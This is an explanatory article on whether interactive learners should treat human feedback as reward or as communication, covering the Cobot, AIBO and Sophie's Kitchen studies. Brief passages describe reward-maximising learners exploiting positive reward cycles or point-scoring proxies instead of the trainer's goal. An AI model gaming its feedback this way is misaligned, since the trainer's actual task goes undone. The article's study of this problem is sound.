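# Human feedback as reward signal or as communication in the history of interactive machine learning

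## What a reward is, and two ways to read human feedback

Interactive machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a person steers a program while it learns, usually by watching what it does and responding. The person may demonstrate the task, choose between two attempts at it, or judge what the program has just done by pressing a key, moving a slider or saying "good". Such judgements, whether praise, blame or a score, are called evaluative feedback, and the person who gives them is called the trainer.

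Much of the appeal of human feedback is that judging a task is often easier than doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful advice. Trainers also don't need to write code. In a typical set-up, they press one key to send the program +1 and another to send −1.

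Since about 2000, designers have given two answers to the question of what the program should do with that number. On the reward-signal view, human feedback is a reward, a quantity the learner tries to maximize. On the communication view, it is a message from which the learner infers what the trainer wants. In some tasks the difference is only one of wording, but in others only one of the two views leads the learner to do what the trainer wanted. Telling these tasks apart requires a few terms.

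### A corridor and its vocabulary

Both views borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. A small task illustrates these terms. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and a goal just past cell 3. The learner starts in cell 1 and moves one place left or right at each step, but a wall to the left of cell 1 blocks its way. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the learner reaches the goal. The trainer wants the learner to walk straight to the goal, and gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left.

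The learner's cell is its state, $s$, and a step is an action, $a$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, $a = \pi(s)$. The target policy is the one the trainer wants, which here is "always step right".

A reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, is the number the learner receives after its action at step $t$. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes the function $R$ in advance, and the usual advice is to pay for results alone. A chess program earns +1 for a win and nothing for taking a piece, because a program that collects points for captures may learn to capture pieces and lose. (The trainer in the corridor ignores this advice and pays for every step.) The learner tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from now on:

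$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now, while at $\gamma = 0$ the learner is myopic and only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the straight walk from cell 1 has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. How quickly a given $\gamma$ discounts reward over time depends on how long a step lasts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a system with $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of five milliseconds. Although that $\gamma$ is close to 1, a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

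Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a move is. The state value is the return a learner can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The action value is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

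The advantage is the difference between the two, or how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Under the policy "always step right", again with $\gamma = 0.5$, cell 2 has a value of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Stepping left from cell 2 gives a reward of −0.5 and puts the learner in cell 1. Cell 1 has a value of 1.75, which is discounted by half because it comes one step later, so the action value is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.375. The advantage of stepping left is therefore 0.375 − 1.5 = −1.125.

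A reward applies to a single moment, while a value also counts the rewards that follow. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with honey. Eating honey is rewarding. Opening the jar is not, but it has value because it leads to eating the honey. Values also have to be consistent with one another. If the honey is the only reason to open the jar, it would be incoherent to place a high value on opening it and a low value on reaching into it. Rewards don't have this constraint, so a person with lactose intolerance can coherently find ice cream rewarding and the nausea that follows unpleasant. When a trainer presses +1, it therefore matters a good deal whether the learner treats the number as a reward or as a value.

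### From the pigeon to the sticker

Teaching by reward is much older than computers. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments on how animals learn from the results of their actions, and his law of effect holds that actions with satisfying results become more likely. B. F. Skinner built the study of operant conditioning on this law in the 1930s. The word "shaping" comes from this school and means teaching a new sequence of actions by rewarding the stages along the way. Ho and colleagues give the example of training a pigeon to peck a button and then eat from a hopper. The trainer gives it food first for moving towards the button, later for touching it, and later still for pecking it. Knox and Stone call the training of machines by human reward "interactive shaping".

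In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues imagine Eve, a four-year-old whose proud parents give her some stickers when she uses the toilet for the first time. Her parents may be counting on her love of stickers, expecting her to conclude that using the toilet is how to get them and to use it again for that reason. Or they may be counting on her to see that they don't hand out stickers for nothing, and to conclude that using the toilet was the right thing to do. The stickers are the same in both cases, but the parents expect Eve to draw a different inference from them.

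Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* gives two decent reasons to expect people to think in incentives. People feel pleasure and pain, and may project that experience onto whoever they are teaching. They are also good at using what others want to predict what they will do, and setting up an incentive uses that skill directly. The reward-signal view is also practical for designers of learning machines, who can take an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, replace its reward function with the trainer's feedback, and avoid modelling the trainer's mind.

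The best everyday argument for reading feedback as communication is that praise can change behaviour even after it stops. *Social is special* describes Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't much like them at first, but he keeps writing that way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that only maximised praise ought to drift back to its old habits once the praise stopped, as an animal stops visiting a tree that no longer has honey. A defender of conditioning could answer that clear prose had by then earned Allen other rewards, from other readers, and the story alone cannot rule that out. It does show that people expect the effect of praise to outlast the praise, which would be odd if they saw praise only as a reward.

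### Two learners

In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, wrote each view down as a learning rule. Let $f$ be the number the trainer gives. A reward-maximising learner puts $f$ where the reward would go and adds the best it can hope for afterwards, where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

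It then takes the action with the highest $Q$. The other learner, which the paper calls action-signalling, treats the target policy $\pi^*$ as an unknown and uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy best explains the history $h$ of feedback so far:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

It takes the action that is most probably correct. Everything turns on the term $P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$, the learner's assumption about how trainers behave. Ho and colleagues used a smooth curve on which positive feedback is likely after a correct action and negative feedback after a wrong one:

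$$P(f \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda f}}, \qquad P(f \mid \text{incorrect}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda f}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how reliable the learner assumes the trainer is. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and the learner in cell 2 of the corridor starts with even odds between left and right. It tries each once and receives +1 for right and −0.5 for left. These multiply the odds in favour of right by $e^2$ and $e^1$, giving odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of roughly 95%. The calculation does not include any feedback the trainer might give on later steps.

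### Where the two readings agree

If $\gamma = 0$ in the maximiser's rule, the second term vanishes and $Q(s,a)$ equals $f(s,a)$. In cell 2 the maximiser then compares +1 with −0.5 and steps right, as the action-signalling learner does, so an observer could not tell the two programs apart. The same is true for any $\gamma$ in a task with only one step, because there is no later reward to collect. Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the example of pressing a particular lever once. The learner presses the lever whether the trainer's reward works as an incentive or as a signal.

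The two readings can lead to different behaviour when actions have later consequences and the learner takes them into account. A far-sighted maximiser that steps left from cell 2 receives −0.5, but can then earn +1 again by walking right over the same ground. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on $\gamma$ and the sizes of the trainer's numbers. If it is, the trainer has created a positive reward cycle, a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting state with net positive feedback. The action-signalling learner has no reason to take the detour, because a second +1 for the same step only adds evidence for what it already had reason to believe.

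The maximiser can do better with a different trainer. Suppose she says nothing until the learner steps from cell 3 to the goal, and then gives +1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the maximiser works backwards from the goal. Stepping right is worth 1 in cell 3 and 0.5 in cell 2, where stepping left is worth only 0.125, so it learns the whole route from rewards for the last step alone. The action-signalling learner finds out what to do in cell 3 but has no evidence about cell 2. Ho and colleagues make the same comparison with a dog, a path and a garden. Neither learner is better in general, because each needs a trainer who gives the kind of feedback it assumes. The paper's experiments use this mismatch to find out which kind people give.

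Silence complicates even a one-step task. In the formula above, a response of 0 is equally probable whether the action was right or wrong, so the action-signalling learner's beliefs don't change when the trainer stops responding. A maximiser that keeps learning and records each silence as a reward of 0 will lower its estimate until it has no reason to prefer the action, like the animal at the empty tree. In one-step tasks, the two readings therefore match only while the trainer keeps responding, or if the learner stops updating when she stops responding.

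The readings overlap so much that a system's label is a poor guide to what it does. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009 to train agents by button press, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone describe it as reward maximisation with $\gamma = 0$. Zhang and colleagues place it among the algorithms that treat feedback as a value rather than a reward. Both descriptions are correct, since at $\gamma = 0$ a model of the reward is also a model of the action value.

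### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about the two views often run together three questions whose answers need not agree.

What people mean by their feedback is a psychological question. Researchers can study it by asking people directly, or by working out what sort of learner their pattern of praise and blame would suit. But the answer does not determine how well a reward-maximising learner will learn from the feedback. People might intend their praise as communication and still produce numbers that such a learner happens to learn well from, or they might intend it as an incentive and design the incentive badly.

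Engineers can leave intentions aside and ask which reading makes a learner perform best. Knox and Stone separate the learning objective, which is what the algorithm maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants and the algorithm doesn't know. A learner can do well on its learning objective and still fail at the task. In their example, a trainer teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding only the moves that bring it closer. In some settings, a robot that maximises the sum of all her future rewards will not do what she wants, even though her feedback was sensible. They therefore treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as a design choice and judge it by task performance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they add that designers should choose a discount factor to suit the feedback people naturally give, instead of assuming that people will adapt to the algorithm.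 They grant that instructions and practice can change how trainers behave, but the change may not be enough.

The discount factor affects what a reward function can express. Knox and Stone note that at $\gamma = 0$ it can encode a policy, an instruction for each state, but not the purpose behind it. At $\gamma = 1$ it can encode a goal, for instance by giving a reward of −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0. If someone blocks the usual path, a learner that has only the policy keeps walking into the obstruction, whereas one that knows the goal can look for another route and may even find a better one than the trainer knew.

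For either kind of learner, the number does not include the trainer's reasons. When the trainer in the corridor gives −0.5 for a step left, she may object to the direction, the cell the learner has just entered, or how long the task is taking. Her reason hardly matters in a corridor of three cells. Skinner's pigeons had a harder version of this problem because they could not tell which of their recent movements had brought the food, and some went on repeating movements that had nothing to do with it.

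## Cobot and the first agents trained by praise and blame

In May 2000, users of the online community LambdaMOO became able to reward and punish Cobot, a program that interacted with them there. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes the next five months. People had tried to train machines like animals before, but Cobot learned from ordinary users who had their own reasons for praising it or not bothering to.

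LambdaMOO is a text-only world modelled on a mansion. Its users move between rooms, talk, and act by typing verbs. If someone types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that this person comforts Buster. Cobot connected to LambdaMOO as a user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, where five to twenty people were usually present.

For its first months in LambdaMOO, from September 1999, Cobot only responded to others. It counted who did what to whom, and could tell users who their most frequent companions were or who behaved like them. It could also chat, partly by quoting from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users directed about 3 in every 1,000 Living Room events at Cobot before it offered its statistics, and more than 50 afterwards. Some of those events were hugs and spankings, but Cobot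 did not yet learn from them.

Isbell and colleagues then wanted Cobot to act without being prompted. They doubted they could write rules for when users would welcome a joke or a change of topic, and they expected any such rules to become outdated as tastes changed, so they decided to let the users teach Cobot.

### How a hug became a number

Cobot chose among nine actions. Four of them started a conversation about sports or politics, by proposing the subject or quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, say, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users it had never seen interact, or stay silent. It chose an action only every few minutes, because people in LambdaMOO had little patience with talkative software.

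Any user could respond with the verbs "reward" and "punish", which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. Isbell and colleagues also counted some verbs users already aimed at one another, treating a hug as a small reward and a spank as a small punishment. Cobot added up the feedback that arrived before its next action and credited the total to the action it had just taken. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as it would with any other reward (Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, according to Knox and Stone).

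This method sometimes credited the wrong action. Cobot also answered questions and returned hugs between its nine kinds of action, and it didn't tell users which behaviours their feedback could change. If someone hugged it for a good answer, the hug counted in favour of whatever topic or roll call it had last tried. Isbell and colleagues treated such errors as noise.

The verbs were ambiguous too. Users often hugged and spanked playfully, and a playful spank still counted as a punishment. Another part of Cobot handled such ambiguity more carefully. Some users used the verb "zap", which gives someone a static shock, as a friendly greeting, while others used it to show real displeasure. Cobot learned how to respond to each person's zaps by watching how other people responded to them. Its reward mechanism did nothing similar, because the designers had decided in advance which verbs were good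 and which were bad.

### One learner for each user

Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate learner for each user, rather than pooling everyone's feedback to learn what the community liked on average. Users' tastes differed too much for an average to be useful. The researchers also correctly expected a few enthusiasts to supply most of the training, and pooling would have let those few decide how Cobot treated everyone else. Separate learners also needed less data. A single learner would have had to work out the effect of each of roughly 250 people being present or absent, from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month.

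Each learner described the current situation, or state, with a list of features. They included how busy the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, which kinds of verb had been common lately, how fast events were happening, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had been a recent roll call. One further feature always had the value 1 and so stood for the user's mere presence. If $x_{u,i}(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ for user $u$, the learner in effect gave each action $a$ a score

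$$h_u(s,a) = \sum_i w_{u,i,a}\, x_{u,i}(s)$$

and made actions with higher scores more likely. All the weights $w$ started at zero, so at first every action was equally likely. Feedback from user $u$ changed only that user's weights.

When several users were present, Cobot drew its action from a mixture of their policies. Suppose the mixture weights ten users equally. One user's policy chooses roll calls 99% of the time, and the other nine users have no preference, so their policies choose one of the two roll-call actions 22% of the time. Cobot would then start a roll call on about 30% of its turns, so the first user would influence its behavior without controlling it.

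### What Cobot learned, and from whom

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and people rewarded or punished it for 3,171 of them, about 1 in 20. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. Isbell and colleagues called the most committed trainers Cobot's "parents".

For most users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform, choosing each action about one time in nine. Isbell and colleagues thought most people had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and might not have had a consistent one. The clearest exceptions were two parents they called User M and User S. User M gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total, and Cobot's policy for M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback 69 times and preferred comments on the mood of the room, which Cobot's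 policy for S chose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under a uniform policy.

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it chooses among actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and about 2.2 if it picks evenly among nine. The entropy was 0.03 for M and 1.93 for S, so the policy for S favoured particular actions much less strongly. In both cases, though, the policy's ranking of the actions closely matched the order of the rewards the user had given. Cobot's behaviour also shifted towards M's or S's preferences when that person was in the room, and it chose more evenly among actions when they left.

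A few users' policies depended on circumstances. User O disliked roll calls most when there had been several already or Cobot was repeating an old one. User C's preferences changed during a series of roll calls. User P followed Cobot to its private room and trained it there alone, apparently with different preferences from those P had in the Living Room. Cobot could learn O's objection only because its designers had included a feature for repeated roll calls. Without that feature, O's punishments would have counted against roll calls in general, although O objected mainly to repetition.

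User B's rewards are harder to interpret. Their pattern changed when B's friends were present, and Isbell and colleagues speculated that B paid Cobot less attention in company. If they were right, the learner recorded a change in B's attention as a change in B's preferences. It could not have distinguished the two from the reward values alone.

### Why the rewards dwindled

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning is working, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues also plotted the total amount of feedback, counting punishments the same as rewards, and that fell too. Users were giving less of both kinds of feedback rather than switching from praise to blame.

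Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. One was that users' tastes changed. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty so highly that a feature they loved in its first week might irritate them later. The reward for an action therefore depends on how often the user has already seen it, and the same joke in the same room brings less reward the tenth time. The other explanation was that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no reason to keep responding, so they stopped praising it for getting things right and let the occasional mistake go. Isbell and colleagues contrasted this with the "automated and indefatigable" source of reward in most reinforcement learning.

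Their evidence for the second explanation came from M and S, who both gave feedback less often over time while Cobot was learning policies that matched their preferences. One would expect this if they meant their feedback as instruction, since people stop teaching when the pupil has learned. But users who were bored with Cobot would also have stopped typing "reward", and no one asked M or S why they gave less feedback. A controlled comparison was also impossible, because nobody could rerun the same five months on LambdaMOO with a different Cobot.

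The result shows that average reward was a poor measure of success, and Isbell and colleagues abandoned it, relying instead on the match between each user's rewards and Cobot's policy. This match is good evidence that the algorithm learned from its feedback, but weaker evidence that users got what they wanted, because the only record of what M wanted was the feedback that had trained the policy.

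Cobot's task was also unusually forgiving. M liked roll calls in nearly every situation, so Cobot's best action hardly depended on what might come later. In this respect the task resembled the one-step tasks where the two readings agree. Cobot had no destination to reach, and it could not collect praise while neglecting its task, because its task was to please the people in the room. Its success with M and S therefore supports using human feedback to train software, but gives little reason to prefer one reading of the feedback to the other.

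### Borrowing from dog trainers

Other researchers came to human reward through animal training. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997), a trainer taught a mobile robot several tasks, all built from the same innate behaviours, by reinforcing successive approximations to each task. Researchers next borrowed clicker training, which the dolphin trainer Karen Pryor helped to make popular with dog owners. The trainer first pairs a sharp click with food until the sound excites the dog. The trainer then uses the click to guide the dog through the stages of shaping, and gives it food only when it performs the whole behaviour.

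Yoon, Burke and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built this procedure into an animated character in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* (2000). Bruce Blumberg, a member of that team, later built a virtual dog with other colleagues in *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters* (2002). They used reinforcement learning, but borrowed the idea from dog trainers that a trainer can make the learner's problem smaller. The dog learned to recognise spoken sounds as cues for its actions, and could learn new movements as well as choose among old ones.

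In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi (2002) applied the method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, explains why they chose it. They had first tried waiting for the robot to perform a behavior by chance and then naming that behavior, but this took too long when the robot had a large repertoire. Pushing the robot into position worked only for simple postures, and imitation needed too much computing power.

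In their system, the spoken word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaces the food. The robot has a map of its behaviours that shows which can follow which. Suppose the trainer wants it to dig. When it sits down, she says "good", and it tries behaviours close to sitting. It pushes with both front legs, and she says nothing. It lifts one paw as if to wave, which is closer to digging, and she says "good" again. When it digs, she says "Bravo" and then gives the command word. The robot cannot yet determine whether the command means digging or the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. The next time it hears the command, it performs the whole sequence, and if no "Bravo" follows, it tries shorter versions until one earns a "Bravo".

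Kaplan and Oudeyer described their method in the language of reinforcement, but their robot interprets each signal instead of trying to collect as many "goods" as possible. "Good" means "search near here", "Bravo" means "that was it", and silence after a test means "not that". The designers gave each signal a meaning, much as proponents of the communication view recommend. One variant in the patent is closer to ordinary reinforcement, because each "good" makes the robot more likely to repeat the transition that preceded it. Both versions work only if the behaviours that are close together on the robot's map also seem close to the trainer. Trainers may differ, for example, on whether waving is a step towards digging.

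Animal trainers also disagree about what the click does for a dog. Smith and Davis (2008) list three accounts. The click may be a reward that the dog will work to hear again because it is associated with food, it may tell the dog which exact movement earned the food, or it may bridge the delay until the food arrives. In their experiment, the clicker did not shorten the time dogs took to learn a simple task, but it made the learned behaviour last longer once rewards stopped. *The click is not the trick* (2021) reports later tests with untrained dogs, which found no significant difference between food alone, food with a spoken signal and food with a click. These results count against the claim that clicks speed up learning in dogs. They matter less for AIBO, because its designers decided what effect "good" would have.

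### People as part of the environment

Cobot's designers assumed that a learner can treat human feedback like any other reward from its environment, an assumption that recurs throughout this history. In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the learner, and the learner does not need to know how a reward came about. The environment of a program in a chat room consists largely of people, so treating their approval as the reward was the obvious way to fit them into the theory.

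The approach also required little work from developers or users. Isbell and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, and most of the extra design work went into handling many users at once. Users had to learn two new verbs, or none if they used only familiar ones such as "hug" and "spank". Asking 254 strangers to write a reward function for good company would not have been feasible. Knox and Stone later pointed out that the same interface works for any task, and that trainers can watch the effect of their teaching as they go. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, which extended the approach to a physical robot, credits Cobot with showing that human reward could fit an agent to a particular person's wishes.

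Treating human feedback as reward did not require people to give it perfectly. Noise, delay and changing conditions are common in reinforcement learning, and a learner with enough data can often cope with them. Cobot's designers knew that their users were inconsistent and understood the program to varying degrees, but they still got clear results from the people who trained it most. They could not tell from their logs whether users thought of "reward" as a judgment of the last action. Thomaz (2006) described earlier systems in which a person supplied reward or punishment to a reinforcement learner. Her experiments with a simulated kitchen gave the first direct evidence that people also try to communicate other things through this feedback.

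## Sophie's Kitchen and what people tried to say through a reward slider

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab asked whether people's feedback is compatible with the reward of reinforcement learning, as Cobot's designers had assumed. They had people train a standard learning algorithm and recorded how they did it.

### A robot that bakes by trial and error

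The experiment was a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and the flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray all start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up or put down an object, or use a held object on another one. To succeed, it must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie can hold only one object at a time, so the task takes many actions. A sample solution in Thomaz's thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), has 28. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

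Sophie learned by Q-learning, a common method that keeps an estimate of the action value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate, $\alpha$, was 0.3, so each new experience moved the estimate 30% of the way towards the value implied by that experience. The discount factor was 0.75. After each action, the game paused briefly so the player could respond. Dragging the mouse up drew a green box and sent a positive reward of up to +1, and dragging it down drew a red box and sent a negative reward as low as −1.

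The game also gave rewards of its own. Every step short of the goal earned a reward of −0.04. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earned −1 and restarted the kitchen, while a finished cake earned a positive reward. But with $\gamma = 0.75$, a reward of 1 for the last of 28 actions is discounted to about 0.0004 at the first. A person could therefore help Sophie a lot by rewarding progress along the way.

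Players could also click on an object before sending a reward, which, according to the instructions, told Sophie that the message was about that object. The algorithm treated these object-specific rewards like any others. Thomaz and colleagues included them only to find out what trainers wanted to communicate.

Eighteen people from the campus played the game. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, though ratings varied widely. Each player trained Sophie for as long as seemed necessary. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and based part of the player's pay on the result. Seventeen of the 18 succeeded, which gives some support to the reward-signal view, because people with no special training taught a long task to an off-the-shelf algorithm. The game's built-in rewards must have helped, though, and *Sophie's Kitchen*,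 the MIT Media Lab's account, notes that people's strategies greatly affected training time.

### Rewards for things Sophie had not done yet

A Q-learner treats every reward as an evaluation of the action it has just performed. In line with this, the instructions told players that they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Many players tried to anyway, and said in interviews that they had clicked on an object to show that Sophie should use it next or leave it alone.

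The game logs support what the players said. An object-specific reward meant as feedback should concern the object Sophie last used, but for eight players, fewer than half of these rewards did. Thomaz and colleagues then examined a case where feedback was not a plausible reading, in which Sophie was facing the shelf and the player rewarded an empty bowl or tray on it. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not progress towards a cake, so they reasoned that the player must have been asking Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such a reward at least once.

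Suppose Sophie picks up the bowl and puts it straight back. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take that one". If all of Sophie's estimates are still zero, and ignoring the small penalty per step, the formula raises the value of putting the bowl back from 0 to 0.3. This makes Sophie more likely to put the bowl back, although the player wanted Sophie to take it.

Treating the +1 as a message would not be enough to fix this, because the action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues later described also assumes that feedback is about the last action. It would conclude that putting the bowl back was probably right. The finding supports a broader version of the communication view, in which a learner has to work out what a signal refers to as well as whether it is positive or negative.

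The study shows that nearly everyone tried to guide Sophie when they had a way to do it, but not how much guidance there is in the signals of a trainer who has only a +1 key and a −1 key. The interface invited guidance. Its instructions explained a click on an object as "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", and people who can point at things will tend to do so to direct attention. Some players also said they had not understood what an object reward meant to Sophie, and a few of the rewards to the bowl might have been ordinary praise for turning towards the shelf. But the measure could also have missed a good deal of guidance, since a general reward given in anticipation of the next action looks the same in the logs as a late reward for the previous one.

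### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that this was because players gave more praise as Sophie improved. But most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as symmetrical, so a positive number makes an action more attractive by as much as an equal negative number makes it less attractive. If a player sends +0.5 to encourage the robot, Sophie, after a useless action, the estimated value of that action rises above the near-zero estimates for actions Sophie has not tried, and Sophie is likely to repeat it. For a learner that looks far ahead, surplus praise can also create cycles of actions with a net positive reward.

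Thomaz and colleagues suggested two explanations for the bias. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and felt bad about punishing it. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Punishment may also have seemed to have no effect. When a Q-learner receives −1 for an action, it lowers its estimate of that action in that state, but the player sees no difference until the learner returns to the state, which may take a long time. A player who saw no change might conclude that Sophie ignored punishment and stop using it.

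Players may also have punished less because the instructions told them that the game punished disasters automatically. And if they often used a positive reward to point at the object they wanted next, some of the apparent praise was guidance. The study did not separate these influences, so the 69.8% figure, though it describes the rewards the learner received well, is a poor estimate of how often people approve of what a robot has done.

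### Trainers who adapt to the learner

Because Cobot's users had given less feedback over time, Thomaz and colleagues expected Sophie's trainers to do the same. Instead, rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many players were giving about one reward per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, compared with roughly one reward per 20 actions for Cobot.

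The different settings help explain the two results. Cobot's users were chatting with friends over five months and had no particular reason to keep training a program. Sophie's trainers had a single session, a definite goal and a payment that depended on reaching it. They also told the interviewers that they had become more generous once they realised their feedback was working. Several said Sophie learned in stages, with large, sudden improvements. This accurately describes Q-learning, which explores more or less at random at first and whose learning often becomes visible only after a restart.

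Many players tried object-specific rewards early on but later dropped them, explaining that they "did not seem to be working". The players were right, since the algorithm did not distinguish object-specific rewards from other rewards.

A conventional reward function does not change with its designer's opinion of the learner. Sophie's trainers changed both how often they gave rewards and which kinds they used, so the same action could receive a reward late in training and none early on. This timing was also unhelpful, because Q-learning benefits more from rewards at the start, when it has the least information. If trainers also judge an action by how well the learner has been doing, the value of the reward for that action changes with the learner's performance.

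But this adaptability can also help a learner, because people who adjust their teaching to what they believe about the robot should teach better when it shows more of its state. Thomaz and colleagues called this transparency and made it one of the aims of the next version of the game.

### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal published the first results of the redesign in a companion paper of the same year, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Players could still send rewards with the left mouse button, but a click with the right button now drew a yellow square around an object. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action for a right click. If one came, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Otherwise it chose by its own estimates as before. The click affected which action Sophie tried but did not directly change its estimates,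 and the player could then reward or punish the result as usual.

Thomaz tested the change in two ways. She first trained 20 Sophies herself on a shortened task, half of them with guidance, and gave one reward after every action in both conditions. She then compared players who had the guidance button with players who could give only feedback. Her thesis reports these averages:

| | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Other players, feedback only | Other players, with guidance |
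|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. For the ordinary players, guidance cut the number of actions by 55%, and Sophie spent 72% of its time, instead of 60%, in states on a reasonably short path to a cake. This matters because large state spaces are one of the main obstacles to reinforcement learning, and a person who says "pay attention to the eggs" spares the learner much irrelevant exploration.

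Guidance gave Sophie more information, so faster learning was to be expected. The more informative finding is that ordinary people can use such a channel well with only a few lines of instruction. The experiment did not test whether people stopped using rewards to give guidance once they had a separate channel for it. The new design also still treats the numbers from the left mouse button as a reward signal to maximise, and only the yellow square as an instruction.

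### Looking before acting

The next change let players see which actions Sophie was choosing between. Before acting, Sophie found the actions with about equally high estimated values and looked at the object involved in each for one second. If it looked from the flour to the eggs to the tray, the player could infer that it rated no action clearly above the others. As Sophie learned, it had fewer objects to look at and acted sooner.

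Thomaz put this version online with a simpler recipe that used no bowl or spoon, and compared players who saw the gaze with players who had the same guidance button but saw no gaze. Players who saw the gaze gave somewhat more of their guidance when Sophie needed it. They gave 48% of it when Sophie had three or more actions to choose from, compared with 36% for players who saw no gaze, and 79% when Sophie had three or fewer, compared with 85%. The shares add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three actions count in both.

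Some of the improvement may have come from longer pauses rather than from gaze itself. Sophie spent one second looking at each object she was considering, so she waited longer when she was uncertain, while the version without gaze always waited for the same time. Players therefore had more time to click when guidance was most useful. A version with the same pauses but no gaze would have shown whether gaze itself helped. The results also concern only the timing of guidance, so they don't show how much faster Sophie learned because of it.

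When a robot shows what it intends to do, a trainer can also object before any harm is done, so the robot can learn to avoid a harmful action without first taking it. People do this with children and dogs, who may get a sharp "no" when they look as if they are about to do something wrong. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* later extended TAMER, Knox and Stone's button-press system, to accept feedback on both past and intended actions, and applied it to a humanoid robot.

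### Encouragement and undoing

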